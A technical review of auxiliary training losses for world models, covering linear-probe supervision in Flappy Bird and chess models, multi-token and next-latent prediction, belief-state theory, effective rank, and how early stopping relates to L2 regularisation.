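Unlike weight decay or dropout, an auxiliary loss can give a network information about the world its data describe. If the trainer knows the true state at every step, they can attach a linear probe from the start and train the network to make the probe accurate. A probe will then almost certainly recover the state from the trained network. The network's predictions are less certain to improve. They improved in a small recurrent network that modelled the game Flappy Bird, but hardly at all in transformers trained on chess.

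### How the probe's error reshapes the network

An ordinary probe leaves the network frozen. In this method, the probe's error becomes part of the training loss, so its gradient passes through the probe into the network. Let r stand for the activations at one step, f for the true features of the world and W for the probe:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\lVert Wr - f\rVert^2$$

The gradient with respect to the activations then has two parts:

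$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial r} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial r} + 2\lambda\, W^\top (Wr - f)$$

The first part moves the activations towards better predictions. The second moves them along the directions that the probe reads, and it disappears once the probe's output is correct. All the layers that produce r receive both.

These formulas don't make the output depend on the state. Suppose r consists of two numbers and the output step uses only the first. The network can then write the state into the second number, which brings the probe's error to zero and leaves every prediction unchanged. The method improves predictions only if the layers that learn to compute the state also help to compute the output.

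The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the state by itself and leave the network with little to learn. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses a two-layer head for this reason, after slightly deeper heads seemed to reduce how much the main network learned. The trainer discards the head after training, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run. The main difficulty is getting the labels. A chess program can supply the true board for any list of moves, but no one has a record of the true state of the world that ordinary text describes.

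### A recurrent network in Flappy Bird

In *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained LSTMs on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird falls unless it flaps and has to fly through gaps between pipes. The LSTMs learned to predict what the bird would sense next. The bird sensed only its distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 180 directions, as lidar readings, and a separate network compressed these readings into eight numbers. At each step, the LSTM used the eight numbers and the bird's action to predict a probability distribution for the next eight numbers and whether the game would end. A linear probe had to read the bird's height, vertical speed and angle from the LSTM's hidden state.

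Zahorodnii tried values of λ from 0 to 64 and trained 20 networks from different random seeds at each value. The prediction loss fell on both training and test data as λ rose, and was still falling at 64, even though a large λ might be expected to make predictions worse. A network trained with the probe predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without it.

The probe loss also made features it did not cover easier to decode. At λ = 64, these features were easier to decode than in an untrained network, while in networks trained without the probe they were not, although Zahorodnii shows only four networks per setting. *SkyNet* (2026) reports a weaker effect of this kind in a card-playing system, where training with auxiliary heads left weak, linearly decodable information about hidden cards that the baseline did not retain.

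Training also became more stable. Many of the LSTMs diverged, meaning that their loss blew up and never recovered. These are the shares that reached epoch 500 without diverging:

| Size of the LSTM | Without the probe loss | With the probe loss (λ = 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 units | 7.5% | 30% |
| 256 units | 10% | 62.5% |

Some of the improvement in prediction may therefore come from smoother training rather than a better model of the game. The world-model explanation is somewhat better supported by another test, in which Zahorodnii cut the networks off from the lidar and fed them their own predictions. Errors then grew more slowly in the networks trained with the probe, but only while the bird was between pipes, not while it was passing through them. Zahorodnii did not edit the hidden state, so it is unknown whether the predictions depend on the height and speed that the probe reads.

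The advantage appeared early in training, after which the loss fell at about the same rate with and without the probe. Zahorodnii therefore proposed, but did not test, using the probe loss only at the start and gradually reducing it to zero, which would require fewer labels.

### Chess models against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tried the same idea on 24 transformers with 86 million weights each. They used six datasets of chess games. Three contained random legal moves (500,000, 2 million and 10 million games), and three contained games by people or chess engines, the largest being 16 million human games from the website Lichess. On each dataset they trained four networks with different objectives:

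- predicting the next token
- predicting the whole set of legal next tokens, with equal probability for each
- predicting the next token, with a joint probe for the board
- predicting the set of legal tokens, with a joint probe for the board

The probe reads the last layer and assigns each of the 64 squares to one of 13 classes: six types of piece for each side, or empty.

Balogh and Jelasity wanted to know whether the models were sound, which means that they never predict an invalid continuation of any valid sequence. Let V(s) be the set of valid continuations of a sequence s, and m(s) the model's most probable one. The model is sound if

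$$m(s) \in V(s) \quad \text{for every valid } s \text{ that has a continuation}$$

One counterexample is enough to disprove this. To find one, an adversary plays White and makes only legal moves, while the model replies as Black. The strongest adversary looks one reply ahead. It chooses the legal move a after which the model M gives the highest probability to some illegal reply b:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in V(s)} \;\; \max_{b \notin V(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

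The adversary wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game has ended. Each model played 1,000 games, which started from different ten-move openings in its training data.

For next-token models trained on 10 million random games, the joint probe made the board almost perfectly readable and changed little else.

| Measure | Without joint probe | With joint probe |
|---|---|---|
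| Squares read correctly by a probe | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 5.76 | 5.78 |
| Legal moves in ordinary test games | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Games won by the adversary | 97.2% | 97.6% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the joint probe made the predictions very slightly worse. With or without the probe, about half of the adversary's wins came from the model wrongly predicting that the game had ended. Balogh and Jelasity also found no general benefit from the joint probe in another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture.

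Another adversary chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the network chose its own moves from that board, most of its illegal moves should have been legal on it. In the Lichess model trained with a joint probe, only 2.3% were. The rest were illegal even on the board contained in the last layer.

### What the orthogonal gradients show

Balogh and Jelasity also compared how each loss would change the activations in the last layer. Let g_pred be the gradient of the prediction loss there and g_board the gradient of the probe's loss. The cosine of the angle between them is

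$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_{\text{pred}} \cdot g_{\text{board}}}{\lVert g_{\text{pred}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{board}}\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 between the two tasks' gradients would mean that the same small change helps both tasks, and a cosine of 0 would mean that a small step to help one has no effect on the other. The average cosine was between 0.00 and 0.034 in all 24 models, so the gradients were almost orthogonal. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

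This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal. In the last layer, which has 768 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.04 of zero. The result shows that the tasks are not aligned, but two unrelated tasks would give the same result in any network this wide.

A board stored in the last layer is also the least likely to affect the model's predictions. The chess models have only 71 output tokens, so their output step can use at most 71 of the 768 dimensions. The network can store a board in the remaining dimensions, almost 700 of them, without affecting its predictions. Computation at later positions cannot use the last layer either. Like the eight-layer Othello network, the chess models might use a board in their middle layers. A joint probe could have had more influence there, but Balogh and Jelasity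 attached theirs only to the last layer.

### A partial exception

Balogh and Jelasity call the joint probe's effect on soundness negligible, but one of their experiments qualifies this. The Lichess models had seemed fairly sound when games started from familiar openings. To test the models in unfamiliar positions, the researchers started games with random legal moves. The table gives the percentage of games won by the strongest adversary and by an opponent that moved at random.

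| Random moves at the start | Adversary, no joint probe | Adversary, joint probe | Random opponent, no joint probe | Random opponent, joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.7% | 65.9% | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| 40 | 78.5% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 27.2% |
| 60 | 86.4% | 79.7% | 49.5% | 34.3% |

After 60 random moves, the joint probe reduced the adversary's win rate by 6.7 percentage points and the random opponent's by 15.2. These differences are too large to come from the choice of 1,000 starting positions, but they could come from the random seed, because the comparison involves only one network of each kind. The joint probe didn't help consistently elsewhere. On familiar openings, for example, the model trained on games by the chess engine Stockfish lost to the random opponent more often with the joint probe (17.6%) than without it (14.9%).

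If the effect is real, the network may rely on common patterns of play in familiar positions and use the board more when those patterns no longer apply. Testing this would require several seeds and edits to the board after random openings.

### Why the results may differ

The Flappy Bird and chess experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to one cause. The type of network probably matters. An LSTM computes its next hidden state from its current one, so anything the probe loss adds to that state can affect later predictions. By contrast, a representation of the board in a transformer's last layer can affect only the prediction of the next token.

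Separate evidence suggests that recurrent networks learn to track a state more easily than transformers. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Python sessions in which commands shuffled five variables and occasional print statements revealed part of the result. A small pretrained transformer lost track as the print statements became less frequent. A version of DeltaNet, a recurrent network, learned the task with all five seeds and still tracked the variables in longer sessions with fewer print statements than it had seen in training. A transformer of the same size, trained from scratch, did not learn to do so. In *Informed POMDP*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023) found that extra state information also helped a reinforcement learning agent with a recurrent world model learn faster in several environments.

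The bird's state is also continuous, while a chessboard is discrete. A slightly better estimate of the bird's height can slightly improve the predicted distances. In chess, one misplaced piece in the predicted board can lead to an illegal move, so better average accuracy over the 64 squares may not prevent the errors that an adversary exploits.

The probe loss may also have had less to add in chess. Predicting random legal moves already requires knowing much of the board, and a probe could read 95.5% of squares without joint training. In Flappy Bird, networks trained only to predict lidar readings held little readable information about several features of the game.

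Spare width could matter too, since a network with many unused dimensions can store the state separately from everything else. The chess models had hundreds of unused dimensions in the last layer, whereas the LSTMs in the stability test had only 128 or 256 units in total. But a transformer experiment by Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, is evidence against this. Their state loss made no difference at 3.5 million parameters, added 0.4 percentage points at 11 million, and added 8.2 points at 26 million.

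Finally, the studies used different measures. Zahorodnii measured average prediction loss, while the adversary searches for a model's worst mistakes and can win almost every game against a model that is usually right. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the joint probe did not improve the chess models' average loss either.

### Other tests of state losses

Gokul and Meher's main experiments show how easily the effect of another change can be mistaken for the effect of a state loss. Their transformers took a series of operations as input, such as folds in a sheet of paper, and predicted the result. Auxiliary heads were trained to predict the exact state after each operation. The models were trained on one to four operations and tested on five to eight. The researchers also compared absolute position encoding with RoPE, which encodes the distance between tokens.

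| Training | Paper folding | Shifting rows and columns of a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Absolute positions and state loss | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| RoPE | 65.1% | 57.5% |
| RoPE and state loss | 66.7% | 59.8% |

RoPE accounts for nearly all of the 66.7% that the abstract attributes to the state loss. The state loss added about two points on top of RoPE and had almost no effect without it.

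State losses have had larger effects on systems that plan with a learned simulator. These systems work from images, so the results are only indirect evidence about next-token models. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) added a loss for the physical state to one such system and tested it on four tasks. The success rate rose by 11 and 13 percentage points on two tasks and fell by 15 and 2 points on the other two.

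Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, found that a more accurate readout can accompany worse performance. Their simulated robot had to bring its hand, and sometimes also a cube, to a target position. When they supervised only the cube's position, a linear readout of the hand's position also became more accurate than in the baseline, but the robot's success rate fell by 7.9 percentage points in trials that required moving only the hand. Supervising both positions raised the overall success rate from 30.1% to 35.2%.

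The choice of what to supervise matters in language models too. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, 2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to find the best move in a chess position. Adding training questions about the pieces on the board helped little. Questions about which moves are legal and what the board looks like after a move helped most, raising one model's accuracy from 20.6% to 22.6%. Tripling the number of best-move examples instead raised it to 22.2%. The prompt showed the board, so these models did not have to track it from a list of moves.

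Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their models to predict all the legal tokens, using 10 million random games. Against the strongest adversary, these models lasted 81 moves on average, compared with 51 for models trained on the same games with ordinary next-token prediction. They still lost 99.2% of the games, partly because they broke down beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

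### Making the network use the state

A more direct way to make a transformer use the state is to have it write the state down. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters to write the new state as text after every move, on two tasks with eight possible states each. They then changed the internal value of a written state without changing the text. The model's next state followed from the edited value 80% of the time on one task and 91% on the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the upcoming move, the next state changed to match, so the edit had not simply forced a particular answer.

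Unlike with the chess probe, a written state becomes part of the sequence, so later positions can read it. Using it is easier than working through all the moves again. Next-token prediction therefore rewards the model for using the state as well as for writing it.

This distinction also affects whether Zahorodnii's proposal to fade out the probe loss would work. If the predictions depend on the state, the prediction loss should help preserve it after the probe loss is gone. Otherwise, weight decay could gradually erase it. Fading out the probe loss might therefore work in the LSTM but fail in the chess models.

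The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Kim and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model on best moves, legal moves and board changes, and then only on writing chess commentary. With boards in standard chess notation, 50.7% of the claims in its commentary were correct, compared with 33.7% for a model without the earlier training. Some benefit therefore remained after the auxiliary tasks ended, but it may have come from the best-move training. The researchers did not test whether the model had kept an internal board.

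## Auxiliary losses that predict the model's own future states

Trainers rarely have labels for the true state of the world, but they can train a network to predict more of a sequence's future than the next token. This might push the network to represent the state without labels. Some of these auxiliary losses train the network to predict later tokens, and others train it to predict its own later activations. In a comparison on Manhattan taxi routes, predicting activations gave the best results overall, but the advantage was smaller when other researchers tested the same models.

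### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction puts several output heads on shared layers and trains each head to predict a different future token. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 13 billion parameters this way, and it solved 12% more problems on the coding test HumanEval than a comparable next-token model. The method helped more as models grew, and *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes its benefit to smaller models as limited.

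Because the heads predict independently, they learn how likely each token is but not how the tokens depend on one another. Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) illustrate this in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* with a sequence of seven bits. The first four are random. The last three copy the first three if the fourth bit is 1, and flip them if it is 0. After the first three bits, each of the last three is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the heads can predict the right probabilities without any record of the first three. But only two combinations of the last three bits are possible, and a network needs information about the first three to determine which two.

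Ahn and colleagues therefore proposed joint multi-token prediction (JTP). To predict a later token, a small module called Fetch receives the network's vector h_t at the current position and the true tokens in between:

$$L_{\text{JTP}} = -\log p(x_{t+1}\mid h_t) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log p\big(x_{t+i+1}\mid \text{Fetch}(h_t, x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+i})\big)$$

The horizon d is the number of tokens predicted beyond the next one. Fetch has no access to anything before position t, so h_t must contain whatever the earlier tokens contribute. Teoh and colleagues prove that with perfect training, h_t is a belief state if any two pasts with different futures differ in the distribution of the next d + 1 tokens. If two taxi routes lead to the same choices for nine turns and differ only at the tenth, a JTP network with d = 8 may fail to distinguish them.

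The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues avoids this limit by using one encoder to read the beginning of a sequence and another to read the end. The model uses their two vectors to predict the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. If these predictions are perfect, the model can generate the rest of the sequence from the beginning's vector alone, starting with the last token and working backwards, adding each new token to the ending. That vector must therefore contain all the information in the beginning that helps predict the rest of the sequence.

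However, training on every combination of beginning and end is slow. On a dataset of short stories, the original version ran at about 0.2 training steps per second, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary transformer, and its next-token loss was higher (1.013 against 0.929). A later version that sampled 2% of the combinations reached 0.8 steps per second and a loss of 0.926.

### Predicting the next vector

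Next-latent prediction, or NextLat, replaces later tokens with later activations. Teoh and colleagues add a small network, the dynamics model, which receives the transformer's final-layer vector and the next token and predicts the next final-layer vector:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + f_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

Applying it repeatedly, with the true tokens as input, gives predictions for d steps ahead. The full loss has three terms:

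$$L_{\text{NextLat}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_h L_h + \lambda_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}}$$

$$L_h = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{SmoothL1}\big(\text{sg}[h_{t+i}],\, \hat h_{t+i}\big)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p(\cdot\mid \text{sg}[h_{t+i}])\,\Big\|\, p(\cdot\mid \hat h_{t+i})\Big)\right]$$

L_h measures how far the predicted vectors are from the real ones, using Smooth L1, which is a squared error for small differences and a linear one for large ones. L_KL compares the token probabilities that the predicted and real vectors produce, with the output step frozen. The dynamics model is used only during training, so the finished transformer runs in the same way as one trained without it.

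Corners P and Q from the earlier taxi example show what L_h adds. Next-token prediction lets a transformer use one vector for both corners, although the legal turns one block north of P differ from those one block north of Q. Under NextLat, the dynamics model would receive the same vector and the same turn, "north", for both corners, but would have to predict two different results. Some error would remain, and its gradient would push the vectors for P and Q apart.

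The symbol sg means stop-gradient, which treats the real vector as a fixed target. Without it, training could lower L_h by making the targets easier to predict. In the extreme case, the network gives every position the same vector. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) shows that the latent loss is then zero, and that the network can do no better than predict the next token from each token's overall frequency.

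The next-token loss already discourages such a collapse, but the stop-gradient still helps. When Teoh and colleagues removed it from L_h in a test on short stories, both latent losses fell by about 0.02, but later tokens became no easier to read from the vectors, so a lower latent loss alone is not evidence of a better representation. They found the stop-gradient essential for high accuracy on two reasoning tasks.

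Related methods use other targets. LLM-JEPA, which Teoh and colleagues discuss, makes the vectors for a text and its matching code more similar, so it needs paired data, whereas NextLat works on any sequence. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) adds a loss for predicting the next "concept", a unit that the model learns and stores in a codebook.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem behind NextLat has two conditions. The output step must give exactly the right probabilities for the next token from h_t, and the dynamics model must predict h_{t+1} exactly from h_t and that token. If both hold at every position, every h_t is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of a sequence of T tokens:

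1. At position T − 1, only one token is left. The output step gives its correct probabilities from h_{T−1}, so this vector is a belief state.
2. Now suppose that h_{k+1} is a belief state, and consider h_k. The output step gives the correct probabilities for the next token, x_{k+1}.
3. For each possible x_{k+1}, the dynamics model turns h_k into h_{k+1}, which by assumption gives the correct probabilities for everything after it.
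4. Multiplying the probabilities from steps 2 and 3 gives the correct probability of the whole remaining sequence, so h_k is a belief state too.
5. Steps 2 to 4 apply in turn to k = T − 2, T − 3 and so on, back to the first position.

In symbols, the argument rests on

$$P(x_{k+1:T}\mid h_k) = P(x_{k+1}\mid h_k)\; P(x_{k+2:T}\mid h_{k+1})$$

Predicting one step ahead is enough for the proof, unlike in JTP. Longer horizons only provide more training signal.

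The guarantee requires both objectives to be perfectly optimised. No real run achieves this, and a run stopped early misses it by more. Because the proof chains one prediction to the next, errors can accumulate. Hong gives a bound for such chains. If every step adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics model multiplies existing errors by at most L, then the error after H steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

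If each prediction step adds an error of up to ε and multiplies the earlier error by up to L, the total error after eight steps is at most 5.7ε when L is 0.9, 8ε when L is 1 and 11.4ε when L is 1.1. Undertraining makes ε larger, so an early-stopped network would probably lose the distinctions that matter only many tokens later. In *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this accumulation by adding a second, more abstract latent vector.

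Even perfect training would not guarantee that the network represents each state with a single vector. A belief state must contain enough information to predict the future, but it may also contain useless information. For example, the network could store the taxi's first turn in every later vector, and the dynamics model could copy it forward without error. Two routes to the same corner would then have different vectors. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network will merge routes that end in the same state, so whether it does has to be tested.

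### Results on the taxi routes

Teoh and colleagues trained 48-layer transformers on the Manhattan random walks for six epochs, because performance had generally not converged after one. The auxiliary losses had a horizon of eight. They left out the Belief State Transformer because it required too much compute.

| Training | Next-token test | Valid routes | Sequence compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
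|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| JTP | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

All four models pass the next-token test, so it doesn't distinguish them. NextLat scores best on every other measure, tying with multi-token prediction on detours. The map reconstructed from NextLat's routes had only sparse, mostly local errors.

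The theory does not predict this ranking well. Multi-token prediction is not guaranteed to produce belief states but comes close to NextLat on routes. JTP has by far the lowest compression score, despite having a limited guarantee. Teoh and colleagues give no range across random seeds for these results, so it is unclear how much of the 0.06 gap in compression between NextLat and ordinary training is due to chance.

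Beckmann and colleagues argued that an earlier taxi model had a good map but sometimes failed to track its position on it. They also ran their own tests on the released NextLat model and its next-token counterpart.

| Measure | Next token only | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Next intersection named correctly by a probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
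| Intersections where position edits work in over half the scenes | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Steps at which the wrong intersection has the strongest signal | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Recovery from such an error within five steps | 91.2% | 77.4% |
| Long test rides that stay on real streets | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Success with extreme detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Sequence compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The probe for streets, which predicts the next intersection from the current activations and a turn, improves the most. NextLat trains the network on nearly the same task, so one would expect this improvement even if the network made little other use of the street information. But the probe was tested at intersections absent from the probe's training data, so it is unlikely to have memorised the streets.

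The evidence that NextLat makes the network use its map more is weak. Position edits worked slightly less often with NextLat than in the ordinary model. Another causal test inserts an intersection and then gives the network a turn. The correct next intersection was among the five that grew most for 17.5% of streets with NextLat and 39.7% in the ordinary model. Beckmann and colleagues don't take a low score on this test to mean that the streets are missing, because the ordinary model's score also fell during training while its street probe improved.

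The compression scores from the two papers are not comparable. Teoh and colleagues used only origins and destinations up to 50 turns apart, to avoid testing long-range planning by accident, whereas Beckmann and colleagues followed the original protocol, which allowed up to 100. NextLat scores higher than ordinary training under both protocols, by 0.06 and 0.03 respectively. The detour tests also differ. NextLat's advantage is 10 points with random turns but only one point with the legal turns to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

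The part that best models how states change may also be discarded after training. In a further experiment, Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 tokens. Each token rearranged five objects, and the network had to report the arrangement after every token. Neither the ordinary transformer nor the NextLat one could handle longer sequences, but the dynamics model, running alone from the first vector onwards, was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 tokens. In this case NextLat learned a reusable update rule, but the transformer left after training could not apply it beyond the training length.

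### Does low rank mean a better world model?

Effective rank estimates how many directions a network's activations really occupy. Teoh and colleagues collect the vectors from many positions in a matrix and compute its singular values σ_i, which measure how much of the data lies along each direction. They then turn these into shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

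Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

Manhattan's street map is small compared with the space of possible routes, so a compact representation is a plausible sign that the network has discarded irrelevant history. Teoh and colleagues interpret NextLat's rank of 52.7, compared with 160.1 for ordinary training, as such a sign. But multi-token prediction reduced the rank almost as much, to 57.7, without improving on ordinary training's compression score. The comparison is also slightly uneven because they measured the multi-token and JTP models at different points in the network from the other two.

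Low rank can also mean that a network has learned very little. Beckmann and colleagues followed an ordinary taxi model through training and counted the dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variation between its intersections. At step 50, one dimension was enough, and only 0.3% of intersections could be decoded reliably. By step 300,000, the count had risen to 204 dimensions, and 99.6% of intersections could be decoded reliably. The model trained on shortest paths used only 162 dimensions, fewer than the 183 in the NextLat model, but its map was much worse than those of the ordinary and NextLat models.

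Effective rank also depends on the scale of each direction, which can change without affecting the predictions. Hong proves that any invertible linear change to the final vectors leaves the token probabilities the same if the output weights change to match. Stretching the weak directions until all singular values are equal could therefore raise the effective rank of a 384-dimensional network to 384 without changing any predictions.

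Low rank alone is evidence of compression. It supports the claim of a better world model only if the network still distinguishes the states that matter. The NextLat taxi model does, since nearly all intersections can be decoded from it. But the same is true of the ordinary model, which has three times the effective rank, so the extra compression made little difference to how well position could be decoded.

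Sequence compression can mislead for a similar reason. In the run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, it was already 0.404 at step 200, when only 1.8% of the test rides stayed on real streets. The model often accepted the same wrong continuations after both routes.

### Planning and stories

In the path-star task, several separate paths lead out from a central node. The network receives a shuffled list of links, along with the centre and the end of one path, and has to write out that path. Unlike a city map, the graph changes with every example, so the network has to work it out from the prompt. After the first step, each node has only one way onward, and a network trained on next tokens soon learns to follow it but guesses the first step. Hu and colleagues prove that once a network has perfected this shortcut, learning the right first step is at least as hard as a parity problem, which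 means judging whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, a kind of problem that gradient descent is known to be bad at.

The shortcut therefore shows how a network can predict most tokens very well without learning the structure it needs for one of them. In tests that generated new graphs for every batch, the Belief State Transformer and JTP solved several graph sizes that multi-token prediction could not. Teoh and colleagues made the task harder by using a fixed set of 200,000 training graphs. Over five seeds, NextLat solved close to 100% of cases on all three graph sizes. The Belief State Transformer solved graphs with two or five paths but began to fail with seven.

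Hu and colleagues probed the Belief State Transformer during training and found that its vectors contained information about the end of the path early on, and about the nodes nearer the start only later. Early stopping between these points could therefore leave a model that represents the destination but not the route there.

How far ahead an auxiliary loss trains the network to predict can matter more than whether the network predicts tokens or vectors. In the number puzzle Countdown, the network must combine four numbers to reach a target.

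| Training | Solved with d = 1 | Solved with d = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token | 39.2% | 57.3% |
| JTP | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| NextLat | 54.8% | 58.7% |

Ordinary training solved 33.1% of problems. NextLat outperformed multi-token prediction by a large margin at the short horizon, but only slightly at the long one. At d = 1, most of NextLat's improvement came from L_h, since training with L_h but without L_KL solved 50.7%.

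On TinyStories, a collection of 2.7 million synthetic children's stories, Teoh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the tokens 1 to 20 places ahead from a single vector. NextLat predicted the next token as well as ordinary training did, and probes on its vectors were the most accurate at long distances. The other auxiliary losses made next-token prediction worse, and the probes on the multi-token and JTP models quickly became less accurate with distance. NextLat's vectors therefore contain more information about distant tokens, but the probes tested only token prediction, so it is unknown whether the vectors also contain more information about the characters and events in the stories.

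### Language models and the cost of training

The gains are much smaller on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web pages. Average benchmark accuracy was 59.21% for NextLat with a horizon of two, 58.79% with a horizon of one, and 58.82% for ordinary training. NextLat had slightly worse perplexity on the training distribution than ordinary training (10.88 against 10.52), though multi-token prediction (11.00) and JTP (11.18) were worse still. A 0.39-point difference in accuracy, with no repeated runs reported, is weak evidence of any improvement.

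The clearer benefit was faster text generation, up to 3.3 times as fast, because the dynamics model can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once. Training covered only two steps, but an average of 4.6 drafted tokens were correct on Wikipedia text, so the learned transitions remained usable beyond the steps covered in training.

Training itself costs more, especially with long horizons. These are the speeds for the language models on one GPU:

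| Training | Parameters (d = 1) | Steps per second, d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.32 billion | 3.09 | – | – |
| Belief State Transformer | 2.57 billion | 0.89 | – | – |
| Multi-token | 1.37 billion | 2.80 | 2.58 | 1.70 |
| JTP | 1.34 billion | 3.15 | 2.92 | 2.02 |
| NextLat | 1.40 billion | 3.09 | 2.79 | 1.73 |

The Belief State Transformer has no horizon, and its speed was measured when training on 10% of the combinations of beginning and end. JTP's small speed lead over ordinary training at d = 1 is probably a software artefact. NextLat adds almost no training time at a horizon of one, but at a horizon of eight an ordinary model could take nearly 1.8 times as many steps as NextLat in the same time. The taxi comparison used a horizon of eight and trained every model for the same number of epochs, so NextLat probably had more compute as well as a different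 objective.

NextLat may still be worth using when training data is limited. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, trained small language models on 10 million words. In a matched comparison, NextLat raised accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test, by 0.83 points and made the models' predictions fit human reading data better. Changing the attention mechanism had a larger effect on BLiMP, about 2.5 points. With 100 million words, NextLat's effect on BLiMP was smaller than the difference between random seeds.

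The latent loss would also be a poor guide to when to stop training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter run, L_h rose near the end of training, as the learning rate fell. Changing the loss or the weight decay of the dynamics model did not prevent this. Over the same period, the transformer accepted a growing share of the drafted tokens. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the scale or geometry of the vectors had changed while the transitions stayed coherent. A patience rule based on L_h could have ended the run while the model was still improving.

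## What early stopping leaves unlearned

Early stopping and an L2 penalty both keep the weights small, so people who train models often treat early stopping as a version of the penalty that needs less compute. For a linear model the two are nearly equivalent, and the algebra shows that a model stopped early will lack the features that lower the loss only slightly. In networks that memorise before they generalise, weight decay produces the structured solution, whereas early stopping ends training before the network reaches it. A world model can also be incomplete when the model's predictions already look fully learned. One taxi model predicted the legal turns at each corner almost perfectly long before it tracked its position reliably.

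### Why stopping early resembles an L2 penalty

In a simple case, a model has one weight w, whose best value is w\*, and its loss is ½s(w − w\*)². The curvature s determines how steeply the loss rises as w moves away from w\*. In linear regression, s is the average squared value of the input feature that w multiplies, so a feature present in one example in a hundred has a hundredth of the curvature of an equally strong feature that is always present. A linear model with many weights splits into independent directions, each with a loss of this form.

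Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta s\,(w_t - w^*)$$

Each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηs. If the weight starts at zero, its value after t steps is

$$w_t = \big[1 - (1-\eta s)^t\big]\,w^*$$

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, adds ½αw² to the loss and trains to convergence. At the minimum, s(w − w\*) + αw = 0, so

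$$w = \frac{s}{s+\alpha}\,w^*$$

When s is small, the fraction learned is about ηts with early stopping and s/α with ridge regression. The two agree if α = 1/(ηt), so halving the training time has about the same effect as doubling the penalty. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and t = 100 steps, the matching α is 0.1.

| Curvature s | Fraction learned after 100 steps | Fraction learned with ridge | Steps needed to learn 95% |
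|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 2,994 |
| 0.1 | 0.634 | 0.500 | 299 |
| 1 | nearly 1 | 0.909 | 29 |

The direction with s = 0.01 takes about a hundred times as long to learn as the direction with s = 1. If the best weights in the two directions are equally large, it also accounts for only a hundredth as much of the loss.

The main difference is that ridge regression holds back even the strongest direction, whereas gradient descent finishes it. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, make this exact. They prove that the early-stopped weights solve a penalised problem in which each direction has its own penalty:

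$$\alpha(s) = \frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-t}-1}$$

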